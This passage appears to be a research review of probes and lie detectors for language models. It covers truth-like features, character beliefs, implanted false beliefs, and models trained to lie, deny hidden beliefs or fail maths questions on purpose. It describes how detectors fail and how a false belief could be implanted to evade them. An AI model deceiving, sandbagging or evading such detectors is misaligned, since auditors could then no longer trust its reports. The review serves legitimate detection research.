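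## Telling the model's own view from the views of speakers it models

A model may represent several coherent sets of opinions, so researchers who search for coherence still have to identify which set is the model's own view. In December 2022 Collin Burns, who led the work on contrast-consistent search, proposed listing every truth-like feature in a model and then working out which one represents that view.

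### A short list of candidates

Burns expected the list of candidate features to be short. When a model reads an answer, it may be useful to represent whether the answer is right and whether a person would think so, but it is rarely useful to represent whether Bill Gates would think so unless the prompt mentions him. Researchers could therefore find one consistent feature, then look for another whose answers don't correlate with the first, and continue until they found no more. Burns guessed they would find two to eight candidates, and thought that even 1,024 would not be much worse.

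Ten yes-or-no facts can pick out the feature for the model's own view from 1,024 candidates, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024, but only if each fact eliminates half of the candidates that remain. Facts that people know can't eliminate a feature that represents the best human opinion, because that feature matches them too. Burns proposed using confidence to distinguish the two features. On questions that only a superhuman model could answer, a feature for what people would say should score about 0.5, because people would answer "I don't know", while the feature for the model's own view should stay close to 0 or 1.

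However, a feature that gives confident answers may still not represent what is true. Astrologers have firm opinions on questions that scientists leave open, and so might a deceptive AI that the model had learned to imitate. Burns suggested that a model imitating a liar has to keep track of when the liar lies, so those lies should be easier to predict from the activations behind the liar's answers than from those behind the honest ones. This test wouldn't detect astrologers' views, because astrologers believe what they say.

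It is also unclear how to count the candidates. Roger's 20 probes, all at right angles to each other, were almost equally accurate, so a list of directions could contain the same feature 20 times. A list of features that classify statements differently avoids this, but only if the search includes statements on which truth-like features differ.

Farquhar and colleagues doubt that the list would be short, because representing many characters' views helps a model predict text. They expect future label-free methods to still have trouble telling a model's knowledge from a simulated character's. Their experiments with Alice's opinions show how much a prompt can change what such methods find. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) still lists features more salient than truth among the main challenges for these methods.

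Paul Christiano, a co-author of the ELK report, replied to Burns that the core question is how simple the truth is to decode. A probe could output the truth, or it could use the model's knowledge to work out whichever answer minimises the training loss. If a single direction represents the truth, the first is much simpler than almost any way of doing the second. Christiano thought it more likely than not that such a direction exists, at least in models somewhat beyond human level. Burns put about 75–80% on his own version of the claim, which also counts models that researchers could easily modify to represent truth this way.

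Christiano's argument is weaker if a single direction also represents what people would say. Burns himself suspected that the truth-like features in 2022's language models represented only something like what a human would say is true.

### What Noor believes about the milk

Some early experiments tested whether a model distinguishes a character's belief from the facts of a story. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2024) uses stories such as one in which a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk and a coworker replaces the oat milk with almond milk. Noor either sees the swap or doesn't. If she doesn't, "The pitcher contains almond milk" is true, but she believes it is false.

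They fitted probes to each attention head of Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model. Probes on many heads could detect whether the statement was true in the story. Probes on most heads did no better than chance at detecting whether the main character believed it, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers were more than 80% accurate. Some single heads carried enough information to distinguish all four combinations of truth and belief.

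Zhu and colleagues then added directions from these probes to the model's activations while it answered questions about what the character believed. The table shows how often the model answered correctly.

| Direction added | Character saw the change | Character missed the change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 33% |
| Random | 97% | 33% |
| Towards "the character believes it" | 96% | 30% |
| Away from "it is true" | 84% | 49% |
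| Towards "the character believes it, but it is false" | 85% | 66% |

The last direction raised the share of stories for which the model answered both versions correctly from 31% to 58%. The gain therefore can't come entirely from the model answering more often that characters are mistaken, whether or not they are. For a second model, DeepSeek-7B, the share barely changed (37% to 38%), so the direction may have done little more than shift its answers that way.

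Zhu and colleagues interpret the truth probes as detecting the model's own belief. But the model's only information about the pitcher comes from the narrator, so the probes could be detecting what the narrator states. A story in which the narrator claims that whales are fish, while a character knows they are mammals, would help to distinguish the model's belief from the narrator's claims.

### Models that make mistakes only for Bob

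Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) used facts that models had learned before the test. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, they trained eight open models separately on each of 12 sets of questions, producing 96 models. Each learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make a systematic error when it contained "Bob". In the addition task, for example, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so he accepts 23 + 45 = 78 and rejects 68.

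In Alice's prompts, the model's answer is also the right one, so a probe trained on them could be tracking either the truth or the model's output. The two can differ in Bob's prompts, which makes it possible to test which one the probe tracks. The best method, logistic regression on contrast pairs, recovered 89% of the gap between untruthful and truthful contexts. When Mallen and colleagues trained the probe only on Alice's easy questions and tested it on Bob's hard ones, it still recovered 75%. This probe ranked a true answer above a false one 79% of the time, compared with 53% for a probe trained to reproduce Bob's answers and 87% for a probe applied to Alice's answers.

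The probes' answers depended heavily on the layer. When Bob appeared, probes in the middle layers usually still gave the right answer, while those in later layers sometimes switched to the answer the model was about to give. An auditor who chose a layer only by its probe's accuracy on honest answers could easily pick one where the probe matches the model's output, even when that output is wrong.

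One set included questions like "Does Bob think that Sydney is in the Northern hemisphere?" The models had learned that Bob says yes for any city east of Greenwich, so the literal answer is yes. Yet ordinary logistic regression probes recovered 90% of the gap on this set, which means that they mostly tracked whether the city is actually in the Northern hemisphere. An auditor would want this, although it is not the literal answer to the question about Bob.

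Contrast-consistent search recovered 54% of the gap after training on Alice's easy questions, but only 15% after training on all the questions, including Bob's. Burns had hoped for the opposite, that label-free methods would benefit from being able to train on questions nobody can label.

These results are good evidence that a model can still represent the right answer while giving a wrong one. They are weaker evidence about whose answer it is. People agree about sums and hemispheres, so the probes could be detecting consensus. They could also be detecting Alice's view, since a model may compute one speaker's answer while another is speaking, as Joshi and colleagues found with their artificial arithmetic. The models were also small by today's standards, and they had probably learned most of the right answers in pretraining, before Bob was introduced.

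### How nearby sentences move the score

If a probe reads the model's own view, a false sentence earlier in the text shouldn't change the probe's score much when the model has learned the correct fact. Schouten and colleagues tested this in 2024 with school science questions, such as whether the shortest day in New York falls in December or June. Before an answer, they placed a statement such as "New York is located in the northern hemisphere" and called it correct or incorrect.

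If a model relies on its own knowledge, a false claim that this statement is incorrect should not change its confidence in "December". If it treats the text as true, it should become less confident, or at least no more confident than without the statement. The table gives average scores on Llama-2-7B from one probe, which Schouten and colleagues had trained without any such statements.

| Text before the answer | Right answer | Wrong answer |
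|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Relevant facts, called correct | 0.78 | 0.24 |
| Relevant facts, called incorrect | 0.59 | 0.41 |

The scores fit neither pattern. Calling the facts incorrect removed about two thirds of their effect but did not reverse it. Part of the remaining effect may be a reaction to the words themselves, because unrelated statements moved this probe's scores about 90% as much as relevant ones did. Unrelated statements had less effect on probes trained with relevant statements present.

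Schouten and colleagues also compared two versions of the open model OLMo-7B. The later layers of the version trained to follow instructions depended more on whether the text called a statement correct. They suggest that this training makes a model more likely to represent earlier assertions as true, even when they conflict with its own evaluation. If so, a probe on an assistant may partly measure what the conversation has already assumed to be true.

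They then shifted the activations of the earlier statements along the probe's direction. This moved the answers' scores as expected, by up to about ten percentage points, so models seem to use the direction when they draw conclusions from a text. But drawing conclusions from a text doesn't require believing it, just as people can work out what follows from the premises of a novel without believing them.

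Varying a model's instructions is a more direct way to separate what it represents from what it says. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* gave two open models truthful, neutral and deceptive instructions for judging whether statements were true, and compared the models' activations across the three. A change in activations that appears only under deceptive instructions could mean that the model represents the facts differently, or just that it is preparing to output the opposite word.

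### Characters that models play

Sturgeon and colleagues measured how much different kinds of role-play change truth scores. They scaled the scores so that the average false statement got 0 and the average true one got 1, then examined false claims that historical characters would have believed. Prompting alone made Llama 3.3 70B identify as the character every time, but it hardly changed the truth scores.

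Training had more varied effects. The table compares training on 300 in-character answers per character, a longer procedure that trains the model on a written description of the character's worldview, and training on bad medical advice. Training on bad medical advice causes emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of harmful answer becomes harmful much more widely.

| Training | Rise in truth score | False claims defended when challenged | False claims used in later reasoning |
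|---|---|---|---|
| In-character answers | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Character's worldview | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Bad medical advice | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The last row isn't directly comparable with the others because its truth scores are for claims that deny or excuse historical atrocities, while its other two figures cover a wider range of false claims. The first two rows show that a model can play a character fluently while its truth scores stay nearly the same, and that deeper training can change both.

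The worldview training also changed the truth direction, which then had an average cosine similarity of only 0.40 to the original. Sturgeon and colleagues therefore fitted a new probe to each trained model. They trained these probes on ordinary facts, on which the character and the original assistant mostly agree, so the probes could be detecting either one's view.

The statements in that study came from the user's side of the conversation. Sturgeon and colleagues got similar results when they moved the statements to the model's side, but the models still hadn't written them. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues tested probes on falsehoods that models produced themselves in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (September 2026). They collected 8,916 answers from three models playing 15 characters, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a Party member from Orwell's *1984*.

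One study defines a model's default belief as what the model consistently says as its ordinary assistant when it has no incentive to lie. The study measured this by asking each question five times with the prompt "You are a helpful assistant" and dropped questions where the answers disagreed with the facts. An answer counts as a lie if it contradicts the default belief, even if the character the model is playing would believe it.

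At first, each true answer followed the assistant's prompt and each false one followed a character's prompt, so a probe could succeed just by recognising the prompt. The researchers therefore also placed both answers after the character's prompt. Two further tests set truth against something that often accompanies it:

- **Character's belief.** The prompt says that Nora privately believes 7 × 6 = 13, without telling the model to express that belief.
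- **Compliance.** The model must put its answer in square brackets, and the right answer is in round ones.

The table shows the chance that each probe ranks a true answer above a false one in Llama 3.3 70B. A score of 0.5 matches guessing, and a score near 0 means the probe usually ranks the false answer higher.

| Probe's training data | Separate prompts | Same character prompt | Character's belief | Compliance |
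|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain facts, outside a conversation | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.07 |
| Plain facts, as the assistant's answers | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| Facts after honest or dishonest instructions | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| Answers that repeat or contradict the prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| Plain facts and forced wrong answers | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

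The probe trained on replies to "Did you lie?" performs well except when both answers follow the same prompt, where it does worse than guessing. So its success elsewhere probably depends on the prompts or on whether the answer obeys them. In the compliance results, the probes in the first five rows nearly always score an incorrect answer in the requested brackets higher than a correct answer in the wrong brackets.

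The last row shows the researchers' own probe. Its training data included questions where the prompt told the model to give the wrong answer, so the probe could not rely on the model's obedience to find the truth. Its perfect score on compliance is therefore unsurprising, as von Klinski and colleagues acknowledge. Its result with the character's prompt is more impressive because the training data included no such characters. The probe scored at least 0.90 on both versions of the character test in all three models. It did worst on fictional characters, perhaps because their claims are true within their stories.

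They expect other confounders to remain. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe did almost perfectly on the extra tests but scored only 0.17 when both answers followed the character's prompt. They also tested only single exchanges, but models often drift into a character over a long conversation.

Because the study dropped the questions that the assistant got wrong, default belief and truth match on every remaining question, and informed people would give the same answers. The new probe seems to detect something other than the character's opinion, but the study therefore can't show whether that is the model's own view, the truth or expert consensus.

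### When the facts override the speaker

Models can also make the opposite mistake and report the facts when asked what a speaker believes. Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts*, gave ten open models prompts of the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The right answer is always yes, but on these prompts the models were 28 percentage points less accurate when X was false than when it was true.

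The gap depended on the wording. It was 50 points for "I vaguely remember" and −14 points for "I seriously doubt". In 43% of the sampled responses with spelled-out reasoning, the model mainly checked whether X was true. For false claims, these responses were right 25% of the time, compared with 76% for the others.

Nguyen and Salim then told the models not to check facts. With "believe" and three similar expressions, accuracy on false claims rose from 48% to 81%. Telling the models to check facts lowered accuracy to 37%. The models could evidently keep track of the user's belief but often answered a different question. So a model's failure to report a speaker's belief is only weak evidence that it has no feature for that belief.

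The study measured answers and attention but didn't fit truth probes. Its results still matter for probes of speaker-relative belief, because a small change in wording may determine whether the model mainly processes the speaker's belief or the facts. Researchers should fit such a probe with several expressions and test it on others.

### If the assistant is also a character

This distinction assumes that a model has a view of its own, apart from the characters it plays. Sturgeon and colleagues describe a recent proposal, the persona selection model, that makes this assumption less obvious. According to this proposal, a model continually infers which character fits the text so far, because pretraining taught it to continue a text as its writer would. The helpful assistant may therefore be only the character that post-training made most likely.

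One response is to treat the assistant's view as the model's own, as the definition of default belief does. This suits auditors, because most users deal with the assistant. On this account, a model that has only been pretrained has no view of its own yet. Du and colleagues found that a probe from the pretrained model works about as well on the finished assistant. On this account, that would suggest the probe detects something the assistant inherited, such as a feature for truth or consensus, rather than a view specific to the assistant.

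The definition can also misclassify a consistent lie as a belief. Suppose training has rewarded a model for denying that it has a certain goal. If researchers ask the default assistant five times, it will deny the goal each time, and the denial will look like its default belief. They could object that the reward gave the model an incentive to lie, but they couldn't detect that incentive from the prompt. A probe validated against such answers could learn to score the lie as true.

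Another response is to look for a feature that stays the same when the character changes. The experiments with Bob support the idea that models have such a feature, and so does the small effect of in-character answers on truth scores. A probe for the model's own view should then give "The Earth is flat" the same low score whether the assistant or the flat-earther is speaking. If the score changed with the speaker, that would be evidence against the probe measuring the model's own view. But a constant score wouldn't rule out that the probe tracks consensus, because what most people think about the Earth doesn't depend on who is speaking.

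Alternatively, a model may have no constant view of its own, only the views of the characters it can play. No feature on Burns's list would then be more the model's own than the others, and a probe score would mean little unless we knew which character it belonged to. An auditor could still compare what the assistant says with the assistant's belief as measured by a probe. But if the auditor pasted in a statement without naming a speaker, a high score might only reflect the beliefs of whatever author the model inferred.

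## Testing lie detectors on honest dissent and sincere error

To catch an assistant lying, an auditor has to find statements that contradict what the assistant believes. Most tests of lie detectors make this look easier than it is, because the lies they use are obvious falsehoods. When a model obeys an instruction to claim that Paris is the capital of Spain, the claim is false, nearly everyone would reject it, and the model represents it as false. A detector that responds to any one of these properties will catch the lie.

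### Six cases and four detectors

The table shows what four perfect detectors would do in six cases where the properties they detect don't all occur together. The truth detector flags false statements, and the consensus detector flags statements the public would reject. The belief detector flags statements the model represents as false, and the intent detector flags statements the model makes to mislead someone. In these examples, the public believes that people use only a tenth of their brains and knows that cakes usually bake at 350°F, and the model accurately represents what the public thinks.

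| Case | Example | Truth | Consensus | Belief | Intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct honest dissent | The model sincerely denies the claim about brains | Pass | Flag | Pass | Pass |
| Sincere error the public shares | The model believes the claim about brains and repeats it | Flag | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Sincere error of the model's own | The model believes that cakes bake at 450°F and says so | Flag | Flag | Pass | Pass |
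| Lie that repeats a popular falsehood | The model sells brain training with the claim about brains, which it disbelieves | Flag | Pass | Flag | Flag |
| Would-be lie that is true | The model believes in 450°F but tells a rival baker 350°F to spoil the cake | Pass | Pass | Flag | Flag |
| Disbelieved line in a play | The model plays a character who says the Earth is flat | Flag | Flag | Flag | Pass |

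Each pair of detectors disagrees on at least one case.

| Detectors to tell apart | Cases that separate them |
|---|---|
| Truth and consensus | Honest dissent, shared error, lie that repeats a popular falsehood |
| Truth and belief | Both sincere errors, would-be lie |
| Truth and intent | Both sincere errors, would-be lie, play |
| Consensus and belief | Honest dissent, model's own error, lie that repeats a popular falsehood, would-be lie |
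| Consensus and intent | Every case except the shared error |
| Belief and intent | Play |

Three cases, such as honest dissent, the shared error and the play, are enough to tell all four detectors apart. Two are too few. One of them must be the play, because no other case separates belief from intent, and the second case can't distinguish all three detectors that flag the play.

Researchers disagree about which of these cases are lies. Cooney and colleagues' definition covers the lie about brains and the line in the play, because both are false and disbelieved, but not the would-be lie, because 350°F is correct. They note that everyday usage also requires an intention to deceive, which would exclude the play. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) focus on strategic deception, meaning systematic attempts to cause a false belief in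 order to achieve something. By that definition, a would-be lie could count as deception even though it is true. A detector's score on these cases therefore depends partly on which definition the researchers used to label them.

### Early tests with truth values as labels

For *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023), Azaria and Mitchell trained a small neural network on a model's activations for true and false statements, according to *Truth is Universal* (2024). The labels recorded whether each statement was true. The model was only reading the statements, not asserting them, so the data contained no lies, despite the paper's title.

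Levinstein and Herrmann replied the same year with *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, which tested the probes on negated statements. The probes largely failed, and *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports that they even misclassified negations of statements they had trained on. This is a more basic problem than confusing truth with consensus. The public knows that penguins can't fly, and so does any competent model, so a detector of truth, consensus or belief would have classified "Penguins cannot fly" as true. The probes must therefore have been detecting something else.

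Researchers noticed that a probe and a model's own answer sometimes disagree, and some took this as a sign of lying. In *Cognitive Dissonance* (2023), Liu, Casper and colleagues distinguished three kinds of disagreement. In confabulation, the model's answer is confident but the probe's output is uncertain. In deception, both are confident and contradict each other. In heterogeneity, the probe is more accurate on some questions and the model's answers are on others. They found that the probes' advantage often came from better calibration on uncertain answers, which is not evidence of lying.

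Even a confident contradiction needn't be a lie, since a probe that reads consensus will also contradict honest dissent.

### Models with false beliefs built in

Testing a detector on sincere errors requires a model that is known to believe something false. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tried to produce such models by implanting 24 claims, usually one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. Nine contradicted basic knowledge, such as that gravity weakens with the cube of distance. Five were technical falsehoods that sound plausible, such as that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane. The other ten concerned news, half of it from before the end of the model's training data and half from after. They compared three methods:

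- **Prompting.** Claude wrote 20 persuasive system prompts for each claim, and the researchers kept the most effective one.
- **Editing.** A method called AlphaEdit changed the weights in a single layer so that, for example, the temperature for baking a cake led to "450°F" instead of "350°F".
- **Synthetic documents.** The model trained on 40,000 invented articles, textbook pages and papers that treated the claim as fact, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

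They then looked for signs of belief in the model's behaviour, for instance by asking it to write code for a smart oven and checking which temperature it used. They also told it that it had just been trained on something false, and had another model argue against the claim for four turns. Edited models mostly failed these tests. Prompted models used the claims in indirect tasks but often gave them up when challenged. Models trained on synthetic documents usually kept them, although claims that contradicted basic knowledge were more fragile.

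Slocum and colleagues trained a logistic regression probe on 200 statements about which category a thing belongs to, such as whether a named company is a company or a plant. They then applied it to multiple-choice questions about each implanted claim. Success required the probe to score the implanted answer as true and the original answer as false. Claims implanted by prompting and by synthetic documents both had high success rates, except for the most blatant falsehoods. Implanting a claim doesn't change the facts, such as cakes baking at 350°F, so these probes don't simply detect truth.

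The result for prompting is harder to interpret. Slocum and colleagues conclude from the prompted models' behaviour that these models never really believed the claims. If so, the probe was responding to what the prompt asserted, which fits Schouten and colleagues' earlier finding that nearby sentences shift a statement's score. Alternatively, the prompt may have changed the model's belief until the challenge changed it back. The difference matters to an auditor because a prompted falsehood is a lie under the first explanation and a sincere error under the second.

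Slocum and colleagues also ran a stricter test, searching for any direction that could separate implanted falsehoods from truths. They implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 subjects with no implanted claims. Each probe trained on 59 of the 60 subjects and had to classify statements about the last one. They included the true implants so that a probe could not succeed just by recognising claims that came from synthetic documents. The probes caught most of the implanted falsehoods. Among those implanted with synthetic documents, they missed all the claims about events after the training cutoff and three of the five about earlier events.

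Slocum and colleagues point out that a probe can pick out an implanted falsehood without necessarily detecting disbelief. They broke one probe's direction down into interpretable features. The direction pointed away from features for conspiracy theories, false claims and hypothetical scenarios, and towards features for what is normal or conventional. They suspect this is because the synthetic documents contained many words expressing surprise. A probe that uses such features may partly be detecting how far a claim departs from ordinary opinion.

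The experiment also doesn't separate what the model believes from what it thinks most people believe. The description behind the cake documents says that professional bakers recommend 450°F. Training on such documents can change what the model represents about expert opinion as well as about cakes, so the output of a probe that tracks consensus could change too. In one transcript, a version of Qwen3-32B trained on the documents acknowledged that 350°F is common advice but still settled on 450°F, which suggests that the two can differ. A cleaner test would use documents which say that nearly all bakers use 350°F and that measurements show they are wrong.

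It also matters whether a model learns a claim as fact or as pretence. Warnings at the top of the synthetic documents that the contents were false had little effect, except on the most blatantly false claims. But when Slocum and colleagues trained a model on chats that told it to pretend the claims were true, its answers no longer showed the belief once that instruction was removed. Researchers could train models in both ways on the same claim and check whether a probe distinguishes sincere error from trained pretence.

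Implanting false beliefs in a model is also a way to evade a lie detector. *How to Catch an AI Liar* (2023) considers someone who uses a language model to spread a conspiracy theory. An ordinary model will have learned many facts that contradict the theory, so a detector could catch the lie. The propagandist could edit the model to remove that knowledge, or train a new one on filtered text. The resulting model could then write the same propaganda in sincere error, and a perfect belief detector would not flag it.

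### Probes trained to detect an intention

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) took a different approach in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*. As Natarajan and colleagues describe it, the model receives a factual statement twice, once after being told to pretend to be an honest person and once after being told to pretend to be a deceptive one. The probe learns to tell which instruction preceded the statement. The researchers drop the last five tokens of the statement, so the probe gets "The blue whale is the" but not the "largest" or "smallest" that follows. It therefore can't succeed in training by detecting whether the full statement is true or widely accepted.

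Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that, in scenarios such as a model hiding insider trading, the probes caught at least 96% of deceptive answers while flagging 1% of honest ones. When Cooney and colleagues repeated the work, they found a discrepancy in the released code for setting the threshold. The code used the 99th percentile of individual token scores, pooled across the ordinary answers, although the probe judges an answer by its average score. This threshold can be too low if the honest answers with high averages are short, because they contribute few tokens to the pool. With the correction, the share of deceptive answers caught on a role-playing dataset fell from 96% to 73.2%.

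Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 such probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the pair of instructions, the facts, the layer and the tokens. The choice of instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance, and the choice of facts for only 2.5%. They then wrote instructions for particular kinds of deception, such as evasion, concealment and white lies, and tested the probes on ten datasets. They scored each probe by the chance that it ranks a deceptive answer above an honest one.

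| Probe | Average score |
|---|---|
| Default instructions | 0.689 |
| Best single probe, chosen on separate examples | 0.721 |
| Best probe for each dataset, chosen after seeing its results | 0.797 |

The last figure is an upper bound, because picking the best of many probes after seeing their test scores benefits from luck. Probes trained on examples from the test dataset scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. The activations therefore contain enough information to separate the two classes, but much of that information may be specific to one dataset.

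The default probe did worst on questions from *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), which measures whether models contradict their beliefs under pressure. The benchmark establishes a belief by checking that the model answers related questions consistently. On the benchmark's set of known facts, the default probe scored 0.374, so it tended to rate honest answers as more deceptive than lies. Instructions about dishonesty under pressure raised the score to 0.697.

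Natarajan and colleagues conclude that the probes capture an intention to deceive. The instructions do matter far more than the facts, but the labels record only which instructions the model received. The researchers supply the statement, so the model isn't trying to mislead anyone, and both default instructions begin with "Pretend". A model playing a role could produce much the same training data as one that intended to deceive.

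Fiction and role-play can show whether a probe detects intent to deceive, because they contain false statements that aren't meant to deceive. Natarajan and colleagues report earlier findings that such probes often flag both as deceptive, which a real intent detector would not do. The probes may instead detect a departure from plain factual answers, or an instruction to say something untrue. The compliance test by von Klinski and colleagues also supports this interpretation, since a probe trained on honest and dishonest instructions nearly always favored the answer that obeyed the prompt.

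### Why verified lies are scarce

Smith and colleagues argue that the main obstacle is a lack of examples that researchers can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Such a label is a claim about the model's beliefs and goals, and three problems make these claims uncertain.

A model may give a false answer by reflex, without intending to deceive anyone. Smith and colleagues compare this to a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet and then plays in the garden. The dog may intend to mislead its owner, or it may just have learned that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining when the owner is clearly sceptical, the second explanation is more likely. Similarly, a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may have learned to respond to the name without trying to make Alice believe anything. To test this, researchers can vary what the user appears to know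 and see whether the model's answers change.

Role-play is the second problem. Assistants rarely deceive unprompted, so researchers often put them in fictional scenarios that encourage deception. Smith and colleagues think it is unclear whether the model is then deceiving or following an instruction to play a role.

Third, a prompt meant to make a model lie may instead change what it believes. Its false answer is then a sincere error mislabeled as a lie, and the test will count a good belief detector as wrong for not flagging it.

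Smith and colleagues consider several ways around these problems, including labels based on the model's written reasoning and models trained to deceive. They expect these methods to help but doubt that they are enough. For example, researchers who train a model to deceive must still establish what it believes.

### Models trained to hide a belief

Liars' Bench (Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues, 2025) collects lies and honest answers from open models, including some trained to lie. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) note that existing detectors systematically fail on some of these lies, especially those that the transcript alone doesn't reveal. They trained their own detectors on the benchmark's data from four models. Access to one layer of activations was crucial, but access to more layers didn't always help on kinds of lies absent from training.

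Some of the labels in Liars' Bench may be wrong. One part of the benchmark counts a model as lying if it answers a question about hazardous knowledge correctly in harmless settings but incorrectly when the question sounds harmful. Cooney and colleagues had another model check the answers, and it disagreed with the answer marked as correct in 34% of the supposed lies by Llama 3.3 70B and in 13% of the supposedly honest answers. The checker makes mistakes too, but where the answer key is wrong, the benchmark may count a correct answer as a lie.

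Cooney and colleagues also surveyed seven families of open models trained to deceive or conceal something, and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding, so they built 13 of their own from two 27-billion-weight versions of Qwen. Some of these models make up citations, some deliberately fail mathematics questions in English, and others believe that the user is a woman, or a man, and deny knowing the user's gender. All of them reason about the hidden behaviour in their chain of thought, the text a model writes before its answer. The researchers discarded training examples in which that reasoning did not clearly show the belief.

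The models had trained on this reasoning, so they might have only been repeating it. Cooney and colleagues tested whether the beliefs showed up in unfamiliar tasks. A model that believes the user is a woman should translate "I was very pleased" into French as "J'étais très contente", with the feminine ending. The models based on Qwen 3.5 behaved as intended in 60% of such cases, and those based on Qwen 3.6 did so in 78%. The mathematics models reasoned about failing on purpose in 94% of new questions. A lower figure doesn't prove that a model lacks the belief, because many of the questions have acceptable answers that don't use it.

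Cooney and colleagues tested three detectors that use activations or output probabilities. The first was Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe. The second, a new "Did you lie?" probe, reads the activation where the model answers that follow-up question. The third, from *How to Catch an AI Liar*, detects lies from a pattern in the probabilities of the model's answers to 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions asked after a statement. For comparison, Cooney and colleagues prompted ordinary models to lie about trivia.

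Balanced accuracy averages the share of lies the detector catches and the share of honest answers it labels honest, so guessing scores 0.5. The ranking score is again the chance that the detector rates a lie above an honest answer.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | Ranking score, prompted lies | Ranking score, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
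| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The two kinds of score give somewhat different results. Cooney and colleagues set each threshold so that the detector flagged 1% of ordinary answers. A detector that catches 5% of lies and passes 99% of honest answers has a balanced accuracy of 0.52, even if it usually ranks lies above honest answers. So part of the fall comes from thresholds that no longer fit, and the probes can still partly distinguish lies from honest answers.

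Training isn't the only cause either. When Cooney and colleagues used a prompt instead of training to produce the lies about gender, the Goldowsky-Dill probe and the unrelated questions remained near chance, while the "Did you lie?" probe scored 0.85. The first two apparently don't work for this kind of lie, so only the "Did you lie?" probe's fall looks like an effect of training.

A language model that read the transcripts, including the chain of thought, scored 0.82 on the trained lies. But the researchers had selected for beliefs visible in the chain of thought, so the comparison favours a model that reads it. They describe this selection as a form of circularity, because to show that a model is lying they must first detect its real belief, which excludes lies that nobody can detect.

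These denials resemble a lie that repeats a popular falsehood. Most people would probably expect a chatbot to have no information about a user's gender, so a consensus detector would classify the model's claim that it has none as honest. It would also classify the honest answers to the control questions as honest, such as that the model doesn't know the user's hair colour, so its balanced accuracy would be 0.5. A probe can score 0.5 for other reasons, so this doesn't show that the failed probes track consensus.

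Models also make sincere errors about themselves. Llama 3.3 70B, which many earlier experiments used, sometimes confessed to hidden behaviours that nobody had trained into it. When asked about four such behaviours, it confessed 17.5–20% of the time, compared with 0–2.5% for the two Qwen models. Researchers who treat its confessions as accurate reports of its goals would label some of its honest denials as lies.

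Cooney and colleagues didn't train their models to evade the detectors, but a real deceiver might learn to do so. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) proposes another method for finding knowledge that a model won't reveal, and includes a model trained to evade that method.

### Which cases remain untested

The table compares the studies with the six cases.

| Study | Closest cases | Limitation |
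|---|---|---|
| Azaria and Mitchell | None | The model asserts nothing |
| Slocum and colleagues | Sincere error of the model's own | Training may also change the model's picture of expert opinion |
| Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues | Play, ordinary lies | Role-play may count as deception |
| Liars' Bench | Ordinary lies, trained denials | Some labels are doubtful |
| Natarajan and colleagues | Lies on instruction and under pressure | No separate scores for popular falsehoods |
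| Cooney and colleagues | Ordinary lies, some role-play, trained denials | The trivia test leaves out questions the model gets wrong |

None of these studies reports separate results for correct honest dissent, errors the public shares, lies that repeat popular falsehoods, or would-be lies that are true. The usual precautions remove some of these cases. In their trivia test, Cooney and colleagues kept only questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. This is a sensible way to verify lies, but it excludes sincere errors and would-be lies that are true, because both require the model to hold a false belief.

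Lies that repeat popular falsehoods would be the easiest gap to fill. A model told to lie about the capital of Australia will probably say Sydney, which many people believe. Researchers could survey the public on the false answers already in the trivia test and score the popular ones separately, as in the four-cell design.

Implanting false beliefs could supply the other missing cases. Researchers could copy a model that knows the facts, give the copy a false belief, and have both models choose between the true and the false answer. The table shows which case each combination of model and answer would produce, depending on whether the public rejects or accepts the falsehood.

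| Model | Aim | Cakes bake at 450°F | People use only a tenth of their brains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Be honest | Ordinary honest answer | Correct honest dissent |
| Original | Mislead the user | Ordinary lie | Lie that repeats a popular falsehood |
| With the false belief | Be honest | Sincere error of the model's own | Sincere error the public shares |
| With the false belief | Mislead the user | Would-be lie that is true | Would-be lie that is true but unpopular |

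The original model answers 350°F honestly, and the altered copy gives the same answer to mislead. The answer is true and widely accepted in both cases, so a truth or consensus detector should pass it both times, while a belief or intent detector should flag it only in the altered copy. Adding a script in which a character says something false would also test the detectors on play-acting.

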